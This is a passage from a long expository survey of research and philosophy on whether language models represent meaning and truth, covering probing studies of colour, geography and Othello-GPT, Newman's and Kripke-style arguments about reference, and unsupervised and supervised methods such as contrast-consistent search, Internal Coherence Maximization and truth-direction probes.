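In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) wrote a small logical language whose sentences combine T (true) and F (false) with "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not". The value of an expression in this language doesn't depend on its surroundings. They trained a model with about 87 million parameters on correct equations such as (T ∧ F) = (F ∨ F). No equation had a bare T or F on one side, so the corpus never directly gave the value of a sentence. A probe on the trained model could still tell whether two new sentences had the same value 98.8% of the time, against 50% for an untrained network. Accuracy fell to about 80% when they changed the language so that an expression's value could depend on its surroundings. The probe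 also did no better than chance unless the corpus included trivial equations of the form a = a.

### Colours, places and dates

Nobody ensures that assertions in a natural language are correct, so researchers have looked for traces of things in the world that they can measure independently. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, chose colour because a text-only model has never seen any. Fifty-one English speakers had named 330 colour chips, each with a position in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which the distance between two colours approximates how different they look to people. Abdou and colleagues compared the similarities among a model's vectors for 18 common colour terms with the distances among the corresponding colours in CIELAB.

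The vectors matched the colour space better than chance, but only loosely. The rank correlation for BERT, an early model trained to fill in missing words, was at most 0.26, where 1 would be a perfect match. A less strict method fits a linear map from the vectors to the colour space. With the score for shuffled colours subtracted, this map explained about 76% of the variation for BERT, compared with 70 to 72% for plain counts of which words appear near each colour term.

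Geography gave much stronger results. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of 39,585 places through the base versions of Meta's Llama-2 models and recorded the activation at the last token of each name. They fitted linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from these activations, then tested the probes on places they had held back. For the largest model, R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, was 0.91 for places around the world but only 0.36 for places within New York City, many of them obscure. It was 0.84 for the years in which historical figures died.

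A probe could do well at this without the model having anything like a map. If the activations recorded only which country a place was in, the probe could learn each country's location from its training examples and put every place in the middle of its country. To check, Gurnee and Tegmark left out whole countries while fitting the probe. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. Leaving out the countries raised the average share from 7% to 16%, compared with 50% for guessing. The probe tended to put an omitted country in roughly the right direction but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has spatial coordinates of its own, which the probe has to learn to convert into ours.

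Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, doubts that there is much of a map. He repeated the analysis with static word vectors, which summarise which words appear near each other in a corpus. The vector for a place name is just the average of its words' vectors, and no network processes the name. These vectors reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 on the same places. Most of Llama-2's advantage came from putting places in the right country and people in the right century, and every method ordered them poorly within a country or century. Vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places that share a name, closed most of the remaining gap. They matched one of the smaller transformer models on places and the smallest Llama-2 on dates of death.

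Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why such simple statistics contain so much geography. They assume that how often two place names or dates occur together depends only on how common each one is and how far apart they are:

P(i, j) = P(i) × P(j) × C(distance between i and j)

Here C is a function of distance, and for months and years the real counts fit one that shrinks exponentially as distance grows. Word-vector methods pick out the strongest patterns in the table of these co-occurrences. Karkada and colleagues prove that these patterns are waves if the table depends only on distance around a cycle, as with months. Plotting each month by its values on the two slowest waves, a sine and a cosine, puts the months in a circle. For similar reasons, years form a curved line. A linear probe can recover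 positions in time or space from the waves. The same shapes appear in large language models.

The circle survived even when Karkada and colleagues deleted every sentence that mentioned two months together. They attribute this to other words that vary with the time of year. January and February both turn up near "snow", for example, even if no sentence mentions both months. Here we can trace the world's influence on the vectors. The tilt of the Earth makes January cold in the north, and people there write about snow in January, which raises the count of "January" appearing near "snow".

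Barenholtz's result counts against the isolation objection whether or not he is right about maps. The objection assumes that training cannot pick up any tie between text and the world. This is false for geography, since even averaged word vectors can predict roughly where a place is. But these experiments cannot show that a model follows the facts when they differ from what most of its training text says, because hardly anyone disagrees about where Paris is. The same statistics would probably also place the cities of Middle-earth, given enough text about them.

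### Board positions without a board

Othello offers a more controlled test. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips any opposing discs trapped in a line between two of the player's own. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3". The model learned to produce legal moves without being given the rules or a description of the board. Goldstein and Levinstein report that probes on its activations classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%.

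Li and colleagues also altered the activations so that the probe read a square as having the other colour. The model's next move changed to one that was legal on the altered board. This is evidence that the model uses the information the probe reads. The basic results on colours and places lack such evidence, and a probe can find information that a model never uses. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe could also read the board if it was trained to classify squares as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard extended the work to seven language models, including Llama-2 and Mistral, and found that the models learned very similar features of the board.

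Othello is an unusually easy world to learn from text. A program generated the games by choosing at random among legal moves, so the transcripts contain no illegal moves, and the moves completely determine the position. There were no players and no physical board. Othello-GPT's board is therefore a pattern within its text, which is what someone who believed the isolation objection would expect a model to find. The experiment shows that training on prediction can produce an internal state that summarises a hidden situation and guides what the model does next, but it can't show that the situation is real.

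It is also unclear how orderly the summary is. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe later evidence that Othello-GPT relies on a "bag of heuristics", many local rules that sometimes conflict but give a reliable answer when added up. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues found something similar in models trained on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxi journeys. The models nearly always proposed a turn that a driver could take, but their predictions implied a map containing streets that do not exist, and the models performed badly on detours.

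In 2025 Vafa and colleagues tested a model on planetary orbits. It predicted the orbits accurately, but when they adapted it to predict the forces on the planets, the forces it predicted did not obey Newton's law of gravitation. Le Verrier's prediction of Neptune depended on that law, so a model that had learned only the paths of the planets could not have made it.

### Newman's objection

Even if a model's internal structure matched the world's perfectly, it would not follow that the structure was about the world. The mathematician Max Newman made the general point in 1928, in reply to Bertrand Russell's claim that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman argued that we would then know almost nothing about it, because any collection with enough things in it can be given any structure. For example, if we pair each of twelve coins with a month and call two coins neighbours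 when their months are neighbours, the coins have the structure of the calendar. If a model's circle of vectors were about the months merely because it had the right shape, it would be about the coins as well.

One way to exclude artificial relations, such as "neighbours" among coins, is to count only natural ones. Søgaard (2025) takes a similar approach in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* He points out that distances between a model's vectors are fixed, so we can't redefine them at will, and that many relations in the model correspond to recognisable ones, such as distance in time or space. This helps, but natural relations can share a structure too. The hours on a clock face form a circle of twelve, just as the months do. Even if we know that the circle is a calendar, we can't tell from its shape which point is January. The word "snow" might help us identify it, but only if the word's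 meaning is already settled. In the experiments on places, the researchers supplied the link between vectors and locations themselves by giving the probe thousands of true coordinates.

Søgaard also cites evidence that models trained on different material develop similar structures. Researchers have extracted bilingual dictionaries by aligning the vectors of two languages without translated examples, and linear maps connect the vectors of text models with those of image models. Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that as models improve, they converge on a shared representation of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from. In their tests, better language models resembled image models more closely, though the similarity scores stayed far below a perfect match. Such convergence makes it less likely that the structure is an accident of the text. But an image model is itself another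 representation, so Søgaard calls the reference it can provide "weak".

In the logical language that Wu and colleagues used, the problem affects truth itself. Suppose we read "T" as false and "F" as true, and also swap the meanings of "and" and "or". The equation (T ∧ F) = (F ∨ F) originally had a false sentence on each side. Now it has a true one on each side, so it is still correct. The swap reverses the truth value of every sentence in the language, so every equation in the corpus stays correct. A model could learn from these equations to sort sentences perfectly into two classes, but the equations would not determine which class was the true one.

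English is less symmetrical because people assert what they believe far more often than what they disbelieve. A model might use this difference to tell the two classes apart. But the larger class is tied to truth only because the people who wrote the text were responding to the world.

### Words that refer because their writers did

Some philosophers think a model's link to the people who wrote its training text is enough for its words to refer to things. Saul Kripke pointed out that someone can refer to Richard Feynman while knowing only that he was a physicist, because the name reached the speaker through a chain of people that leads back to Feynman. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this to language models. As Millière and Buckner explain, they argue that a model's words can refer to things in the world if the model counts as a member of a linguistic community whose words have the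 right history. "Paris" in its output would then refer to Paris, even if the model had learned very little about the city. On this view, Newman's problem does not arise, because structure no longer has to determine what words refer to.

The main objection is that Kripke also required a speaker to intend to use the name as the people before them did, and it is doubtful that a model intends anything. Steffen Koch replies that a model's design takes the place of the intention, since its developers built it to continue existing patterns of use. Jessica Pepp would drop the requirement, arguing that a name can keep its reference through mechanical repetition. The case is harder when a model introduces a new name, say for part of a picture it has drawn in text characters, because the name has no earlier users from whom to inherit its reference.

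Søgaard sorts the whole debate into five positions:

| Position | What a text-only model has | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | No meaning | It learns only which forms follow which |
| Inference only | Relations of meaning, such as that a car is a vehicle, but no reference | Text shows how expressions relate to one another |
| Reference through structure | Both | Its internal structure resembles the world's |
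| Reference through writers | Both | It got its words from people who used them to refer |
| Reference for chatbots only | Relations of meaning but no reference | Reference requires feedback from people |

He prefers a sixth position, on which structure fixes the reference of some words, such as colour terms, and chains of speakers fix that of others, such as names. He thinks chains alone are too permissive, because a model that had learned only that capital letters follow full stops would have the same link to the writers of its training text as a good model. He also argues against restricting reference to chatbots. He imagines a base model already so good at conversation that further training leaves it unchanged. The model would be identical before and after, yet only the chatbot's words would refer, which he finds absurd. This argument may not persuade someone who thinks reference depends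 on history, since a genuine banknote and a perfect forgery can differ only in their history.

If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a model's sentences can be true or false, but they need not be true more often than chance, since the words in sentences cut out of newspapers and drawn from a hat would also refer. Their argument is about words passed from one speaker to another, so it does not apply directly to a direction inside a model. Experiments on truth directions don't need it to apply, because the test sentences are in English, and "The city of Paris is in France" is true whether or not the model understands it. We can therefore measure how well an activation separates true sentences from false ones without first deciding what, if anything, the activation means.

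### Whether falsehood is a fault in a base model

Another way to deny that a base model represents truth is to grant that its states are about the world but deny that they are supposed to be true. Thomas Hofweber and colleagues argue for this in *Are language models rational?*. If you aren't the head chef at a French restaurant, believing that you are is a mistake, but imagining it isn't. They conclude that a belief is a state whose standard of correctness is truth. Training on text adjusts a model's states only for how much they help to predict text, so a state is at fault only if it makes the predictions worse. On this view, a base model has no beliefs even if it contains a picture of the world, because a simpler, false picture that predicted the text just as well would not be at fault.

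They allow three exceptions. A model might acquire the standard of truth from people who reward truthful answers, from a camera or other sensors, or from text that its developers selected for being true, but not from text that merely happens to be true.

The argument seems to prove too much. Natural selection rewards reproduction, not truth as such, yet we don't conclude that an animal's perceptions are faulty only if they reduce its number of offspring. Eyes helped our ancestors to reproduce by showing where things were, so we say that this is their function. If a state inside a model improved the model's predictions because it tracked where Paris is, perhaps tracking that is its function. Millière and Buckner similarly warn against treating a system's training objective as a full description of what the system does, though they also think that next-token prediction looks unsuited to giving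 states a function that concerns the world.

The comparison with evolution fails where a whole corpus shares a mistake. An animal that misjudges the edge of a cliff will fall, whatever other animals believe. Training does not penalise a model for sharing its writers' mistake, because the mistaken state predicts what they wrote. It could still favour a state that marked the truth if that helped with other predictions, but on the mistaken point itself it rewards predicting the writers' opinion. Hofweber and colleagues therefore have a good case about shared errors and a weaker one about the location of Paris. Human ratings would not entirely fix the problem because, as they acknowledge, raters reward what they believe to be true.

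Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't imply that a model's states fail to follow the truth. Hofweber and colleagues mention tracks in the snow, which carry information about the local wildlife although snow has no beliefs and no duty to be accurate. Their third exception also shows this. If two developers train identical models on the same true text, and one chose it for its truth while the other chose it by luck, the models could end up with exactly the same parameters. No probe could then tell them apart, yet on this view only the first developer's model could have beliefs.

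They treat coherence the same way. The text a base model is trained on contains contradictions, so they see no reason to require the model to be consistent, and they would not fault it just for accepting both a claim and its negation. The model might still be consistent much of the time, if keeping true and false statements apart helps it predict what people write.

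## Searching for truth by consistency alone

If a base model represents true statements differently from false ones, researchers might be able to find that difference without labeling any statements as true or false. Exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) used this constraint to build a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a direction in a model's activations that puts each statement and its negation on opposite sides. CCS turns coherentism into an algorithm, though it uses only a small part of what coherentists mean by coherence.

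### How contrast-consistent search works

The method starts with yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?" Each question becomes two texts, one ending in "Yes" (x⁺) and one ending in "No" (x⁻). The model processes both, and the researchers record the activation at the last token of each.

The two activations should differ mainly because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one is true and the other false. To remove the first difference, the researchers subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". Most of the remaining difference within a pair should then be due to truth.

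A linear probe turns each adjusted activation into a number p between 0 and 1. Instead of fitting the probe to labels, CCS looks for the weights that minimise the sum of two penalties, averaged over all the questions:

consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence loss = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe could achieve this by giving 0.5 to everything, so the confidence loss penalises any pair in which neither number is close to 0. Here is how four probes would do on two questions, "Are cats mammals?" and "Is 22 + 59 = 237?":

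| Probe | Cats: p(x⁺), p(x⁻) | Sum: p(x⁺), p(x⁻) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right about both | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.025 |
| Undecided | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 |
| High for every text | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.9 | 1.45 |
| Wrong about both | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.025 |

For the first probe, both consistency losses are zero and the confidence losses are 0.1² = 0.01 and 0.2² = 0.04, which average 0.025. The probe that is wrong about both questions has the same loss, so we can't tell from the loss which side of the direction means true. Burns and colleagues measured each probe's accuracy taking each side as true in turn and reported the higher accuracy, which requires labels.

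They also described a way to identify the false side without labels. If two statements that the probe puts on opposite sides are joined with "and", the compound must be false, so the side it falls on is the false side. This works only because we know that the word means "and" rather than "or". It would not work in the logical language of Wu and colleagues, where the equations don't determine which symbol is which. Researchers still tend to use labels. For example, *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting made-up answers, uses its training labels to decide whether a high CCS score indicates a true answer or a made-up one.

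In 2022, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across six models and ten datasets, which included film reviews, reading comprehension and common-sense questions. The models' own answers averaged 67.2% after a correction for favouring one answer, and probes trained on labels averaged 83.7%. At least four of the six models had also been trained on labelled tasks, so these averages are weak evidence about text-only models. For GPT-J, which had been trained only to predict the next token, CCS scored 61.7%, compared with 56.0% for the model's own answers and 78.1% for a probe trained on labels.

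### Every yes-or-no feature is consistent

Burns and colleagues argued that CCS should find truth because few other features of a model would satisfy the same constraint. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy it perfectly. Let h be any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question q, and define a probe by

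p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)

The two numbers always add up to 1, so the consistency loss is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence loss is zero too. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, and its answer to every question is whatever h assigns.

For example, let h(q) be 1 if the question contains a digit and 0 if it doesn't:

| Question | Right answer | p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Loss |
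|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Are cats reptiles? | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Is 2 + 2 = 4? | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | No | 1 | 0 | 0 |

This probe gets half the answers wrong, and no probe could have a lower loss.

The theorem is the many-systems objection in mathematical form. There are 2ⁿ ways to answer n yes-or-no questions, which is more than a million for twenty questions. Each way has a probe with zero loss, but only one way answers every question correctly. CCS requires less consistency than Russell's novelist needed to make the hanging of Bishop Stubbs fit the rest of the story. CCS compares each statement only with its own negation, so a probe could accept both that Stubbs was hanged and that no bishop ever was, without increasing its loss.

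A second theorem covers imperfect probes. We can reverse any probe's answers to any set of questions by replacing both numbers for each question with 1 minus that number. This only changes the sign of the difference inside the consistency loss, so its square stays the same. The confidence loss also stays the same if it treats numbers near 1 like numbers near 0, as it does in the corrected version that Farquhar and colleagues use. We can therefore turn any probe into one that gives whatever answers we like, with the same loss.

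These theorems don't show that CCS will find such a probe in practice. The activations may not contain every feature in a form that a linear probe can use. But this limit rules out little on small datasets. If there are fewer texts than activation dimensions, a linear probe can usually fit almost any division of the training questions. Which of the many low-loss probes CCS finds then depends on the fitting procedure and the activations.

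### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding an irrelevant word to film reviews that CCS could sort into positive and negative. They added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, the CCS probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, 50%. Many of the probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. Others did not, although the probes differed only in their random starting weights. Probes trained on labels could still sort the reviews, so the activations still contained the information needed to do so.

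In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews, and randomly added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes might only be detecting whether the word after Alice's name matches the word at the end of the prompt.

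That explanation doesn't fit their next experiment, in which Alice never gives an opinion on the text. The task was to choose the topic of a passage. Examples in the prompt explained that Alice dislikes capitalism and gives the wrong answer whenever the topic is a company. On new passages about companies, nearly half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, although they did well on other topics. But the effect was less general than the others. Two simpler unsupervised methods mostly gave the right topic, and so did CCS on a model further trained to follow instructions.

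Farquhar and colleagues expect more elaborate consistency tests to have the same problem. A character's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth, and representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe would help a model predict internet text.

If consistency does not single out truth, it is puzzling that CCS works as often as it does. One clue comes from a test in which Burns and colleagues ignored both losses and took the direction along which the differences within pairs varied most, known as the top principal component. Classifying by this direction was right 70.1% of the time, almost as often as CCS.

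Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed each loss in turn on five datasets where CCS did well. Average accuracy on each dataset was between 81% and 100% without the consistency loss, but only 60% to 70% without the confidence loss. The explanation is that the confidence loss pulls the probe towards the directions in which the activations vary most, since the probe can most easily move its outputs away from 0.5 along them. Consistency still contributes through the data, because researchers build each pair of texts to differ in truth and little else.

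This pairing is hard to do cleanly. In the COPA dataset, the task is to choose which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third. For example, if a host served dinner to his guests, the options are that the guests went hungry and that they were gracious. CCS did little better than chance on this task. Schouten and Bloem found that the most consistent direction separated unpleasant events from pleasant ones. The next most consistent direction predicted the right answer 70% of the time, so the model did represent truth, but less prominently than sentiment.

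### Internal Coherence Maximization

Most coherentists require beliefs to support one another, and CCS tests nothing of the kind. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, came much closer to the philosophers' idea with Internal Coherence Maximization, or ICM. ICM doesn't use activations. It searches for a set of "True" and "False" labels for a list of statements, and scores each set by

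U = α × Σ log P(label of statement i | statement i and all the other labelled statements) − number of contradictions

The constant α sets how much the first term counts. To compute that term, the researchers put the other statements and their labels in the prompt, followed by statement i, and record the probability the base model gives to its label. This is nearly C. I. Lewis's test for coherence, which requires each belief to be more probable if the others are assumed true.

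Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. Ruling out contradictions leaves four sets of labels. Suppose the model gives each label a probability of 0.9 in the sensible set, where honesty and correct code are both labeled more harmless, and 0.5 in a mixed set, where only one of them is. The first term (before multiplying by α) is then 4 × log 0.9 = −0.42 for the sensible set and 4 × log 0.5 = −2.77 for a mixed one. The set with every label reversed is just as consistent as the sensible one, but the model gives it a lower probability because it has learned how people use "harmless" and "True". ICM can therefore distinguish the sensible set from its reverse, which CCS can't.

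No computer could try every set of labels for thousands of statements, so ICM starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks a statement, gives it the label the model finds most probable, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes keeps the change anyway, but less often as the search goes on. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the labels ICM found and test it on new statements.

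| Task | ICM's labels | Correct labels | Crowd workers' labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | – | 63.0% |
| Judging solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% | – | 67.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 68.0% | – | 65.5% | 53.0% |

The models were base versions of Llama 3. Another task was to guess which of two blog posts a man wrote. ICM was about 80% accurate, the same as training on correct labels, while human judges scored 60%.

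This is the best evidence so far that searching for coherence can lead to truth. The models did worse when Wen and colleagues replaced ICM's labels with equally accurate ones whose errors were random, so how well the labels fit together matters as well as how many are right. But ICM did no better than chance on a task they designed to defeat it, in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. Always preferring the poem that mentions the sun is coherent, but the model had no reason to connect the sun with quality.

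### Tests of ICM in 2026

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, asked how much of ICM's success was due to coherence. They found that putting a few randomly labelled examples in the prompt was enough to close between 53% and 93% of the gap between using no examples and using many correctly labelled ones. Random labels can't be coherent, so much of the improvement must come from showing the model what sort of task it faces. The researchers also had trouble reproducing ICM. In their run on the Alpaca data, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%.

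A separate problem with the TruthfulQA result is that the consistency rule leaked information about the correct labels. As Shrivastava and colleagues explain, the rule required answers to the same question to share a label whenever they were in fact all true or all false. For example, several wrong answers to a question about Europe's largest non-capital city had to be labeled all true or all false, and they couldn't all be true. Wen and colleagues found that the results were only moderately worse without the rule, so the leak probably doesn't explain most of the success.

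A harder test uses statements in which something else is more prominent than truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact whose political leaning and accuracy were uncorrelated. Even with a prompt to judge accuracy, CCS and nearly all the other methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. These methods included a substitute for ICM that takes less compute, in which the model repeatedly relabels examples using its own earlier labels as a guide. The researchers didn't run ICM itself. Their model was also small (8 billion parameters) and may have lacked the information to judge the accuracy of many of the statements.

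Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, used ICM to get many coherent systems out of a single model. They named a group in the prompt, such as Democrats, Republicans or the people of a particular country, and had ICM find the most coherent set of answers to survey questions. With these answers as examples in the prompt, a model correctly predicted American political groups' views on other questions 81.9% of the time, against 81.0% with the groups' real answers. Equally accurate but less coherent answers did about eight points worse. The results show that the same score can favour conflicting sets of answers, depending on whose views the prompt asks for. They don't show that ICM would find a coherent set of false beliefs about geography, because the questions were mostly about values.

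### What picks out the truth

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues have a theory of why methods like ICM work at all. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), they define the coherence of a set of answers as the log of its joint probability under a model:

log P(first answer) + log P(second answer | first) + log P(third answer | first two) + …

They prove that, among methods that penalise improbable sets of answers, the best worst-case guarantee of accuracy comes from using probabilities as close as possible to those of the process that produced the correct answers. A pretrained model is the closest available approximation to that process. They conclude that the "supervision" in unsupervised methods was already in the model. C. I. Lewis similarly thought that agreement among witnesses can't create credibility. If the training text is systematically wrong about something, the most coherent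 answers may well be wrong too.

In one common method for training models on mathematical reasoning, the model answers each problem many times, and training rewards the answers that agree with the majority. These answers aren't independent, since they all come from the same model. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found that such training strengthens whatever the model already favours, which helps when the answers it is confident in tend to be correct and does harm when they don't. With every method they tried that rewards a model's own confidence or agreement, performance rose at first and later fell. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), performance stayed stable when the experimenters removed the problems on which the majority was wrong, but they needed the right answers to identify those problems.

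When these methods find truth, it is because truth was already prominent in the model. Burns and colleagues had noticed this too. CCS could sometimes do well with a single pair of texts, which would be hard to explain if the truth direction were obscure. But truth's prominence varies with the material, as COPA and the PolitiFact statements show, and with the prompt. When Farquhar and colleagues tried Chinchilla on TruthfulQA, the unsupervised probes did poorly with a plain prompt and better with one that warned against common myths.

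Prominence itself needs an explanation, and consistency can't provide one, since "Banana" and "Shed" were prominent too. Representing a writer's political leaning clearly helps a model predict text, because the leaning affects nearly everything the writer says about politics. It is less clear how representing whether the writer is right would help.

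## Truth directions found from labelled statements

Consistency alone doesn't pick out the truth, so most researchers who look for truth directions use labels. The labels rule out a probe that tracks the word "Banana", because it would fit them poorly. But a probe can still fit them well by tracking something else that accompanies truth in the chosen statements, such as corpus consensus.

### Two ways to fit a direction

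Logistic regression is the commoner method. It uses the familiar weighted sum, but subtracts the average training activation μ from h instead of adding a constant:

p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ))

The alternative requires no search for weights. Researchers average the activations of the true statements (μ⁺) and of the false ones (μ⁻) and take the difference:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The probe is then σ(θ · (h − μ)).

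In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) favoured the difference between means because logistic regression can separate true statements from false ones well without finding the direction that encodes truth. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, t + 3f and f, where t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and f measures something unrelated, such as how well known the city in the statement is. Subtracting three times the second number from the first gives t exactly, so logistic regression tends towards weights in the ratio 1 to −3. The difference between the means is (2, 0), because f has the same average among true and false statements, and this points along the direction that encodes t.

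The direction (2, 0) is better for experiments that change t, because adding it to a false statement's activation changes t to 1 without changing f. Moving the activation along the logistic direction until t reaches 1 also lowers f by 0.6. For sorting statements like those in the training set, the logistic weights are better because they cancel f out. Marks and Tegmark get the same benefit by multiplying θ by the inverse of a matrix that describes how activations vary within each class. They prove that this gives the logistic direction if the activations in both classes are normally distributed with the same spread.

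### Marks and Tegmark's experiments

In 2023, researchers disagreed about whether earlier probes had found truth or only something correlated with it. Marks and Tegmark investigated this using deliberately easy statements and the base versions of Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They filled in templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" and "x is larger than y", paired Spanish words with right and wrong translations, and also wrote versions with "not", "and" and "or". They chose the countries for the false statements in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true ones, so a probe could not improve its accuracy by treating statements ending in "China" as more likely to be true.

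Marks and Tegmark first looked for the activations that affected whether the model called a statement true. They had the model judge "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and replaced its activations one at a time with those from the same sentence about Toronto. Replacing activations in three places made the answer "TRUE" more probable: at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. They fitted their probes to the activations at the end of the statement, because those carry information about the whole statement.

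The probes transferred well between subjects. In the two larger models, probes fitted only on number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", sorted more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly. Number comparisons share almost no vocabulary or subject matter with translations, so the probes must have detected something fairly general.

Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the model used these directions. They showed it two labelled translations, followed by a new one to label "TRUE" or "FALSE". If the new statement was false, they added the direction to the activations at its end, and if it was true, they subtracted it. They measured how far this moved P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), as a share of the normal gap between true and false statements. A score of 0 means that the change did nothing, and 1 means that the model accepted false statements as confidently as it normally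 accepted true ones, or the reverse. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the scores were:

| Statements used to find the direction | Method | False made to seem true | True made to seem false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, with and without "not" | Difference between means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 |
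| "Larger than" | Difference between means | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Difference between means | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference between means | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The three methods had sorted the translations about equally well, but their results in the first three rows differ, which shows that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether the model uses the probe's direction. In the fifth row, adding "smaller than" statements made the probe more accurate but the intervention weaker, and Marks and Tegmark had no explanation for this.

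### Truth and probable text

The last row comes from a test of a rival explanation, that the direction only marks how probable the text is. The correlation between a statement's truth and its probability according to Llama-2-70B was 0.85 for the statements about cities and 0.95 for the translations. Adding "not" made the correlation negative, at −0.63 for cities and −0.89 for translations. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model assigns the highest probability to France, which makes the statement false.

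Marks and Tegmark also fitted probes on 10,000 texts that made no factual claims and ended in either the most likely token or the hundredth most likely. These probes did worse than chance on some sets of statements where truth and probability conflict. The truth directions would do the same if they tracked only the probability of the text, so they must contain something else.

The intervention results are less clear because, as the table shows, the direction from likely and unlikely text changed the model's verdicts nearly as much as some of the truth directions did. Marks and Tegmark suggest this happened because true translations are also probable, but they list the result among their unanswered questions. The interventions used only translations without "not", so they cannot separate truth from probability.

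Neither experiment separates truth from corpus consensus. "The city of Paris is not in France" may be a fairly probable string of words, but it contradicts what nearly every text about Paris implies. A direction that tracked corpus consensus would therefore mark it as false, and so would one that tracked the facts. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they could not distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" with such uncontroversial statements.

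### The negation failure

The statements with "not" were partly a response to a problem that Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, had found a few months earlier. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained small neural networks to recognise true statements from a model's activations, with good results on topics the networks had not seen. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this on an early LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters, then tested the probes on statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges cover three of the model's last layers:

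| Test statements | Accuracy after training without negations | Accuracy after training with some negations |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | – |
| Negated scientific facts | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | – |
| Negated companies | 43–56% | 57–63% |

About half the negated statements were true, so 37% is worse than guessing. The probes had picked up some information but applied it in reverse. We would expect this if they had learned whether the main words of a sentence go together, since "earth", "orbit" and "sun" go together with or without "doesn't". The second column is more surprising, because those probes had trained on the affirmative version of every test statement and on hundreds of negations from the other topic.

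Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably found another property that coincides with truth in ordinary affirmative statements. They listed candidates including "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" and "accepted by the scientific community". More varied training statements could rule out the first, but the others are harder because researchers rely on common belief and scientific agreement to write the labels. If a label is wrong, a probe that follows common belief can score higher than one that follows the facts. Azaria and Mitchell's data included the statement that humans have five senses, which most people believe but is not clearly true.

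### A second direction that depends on "not"

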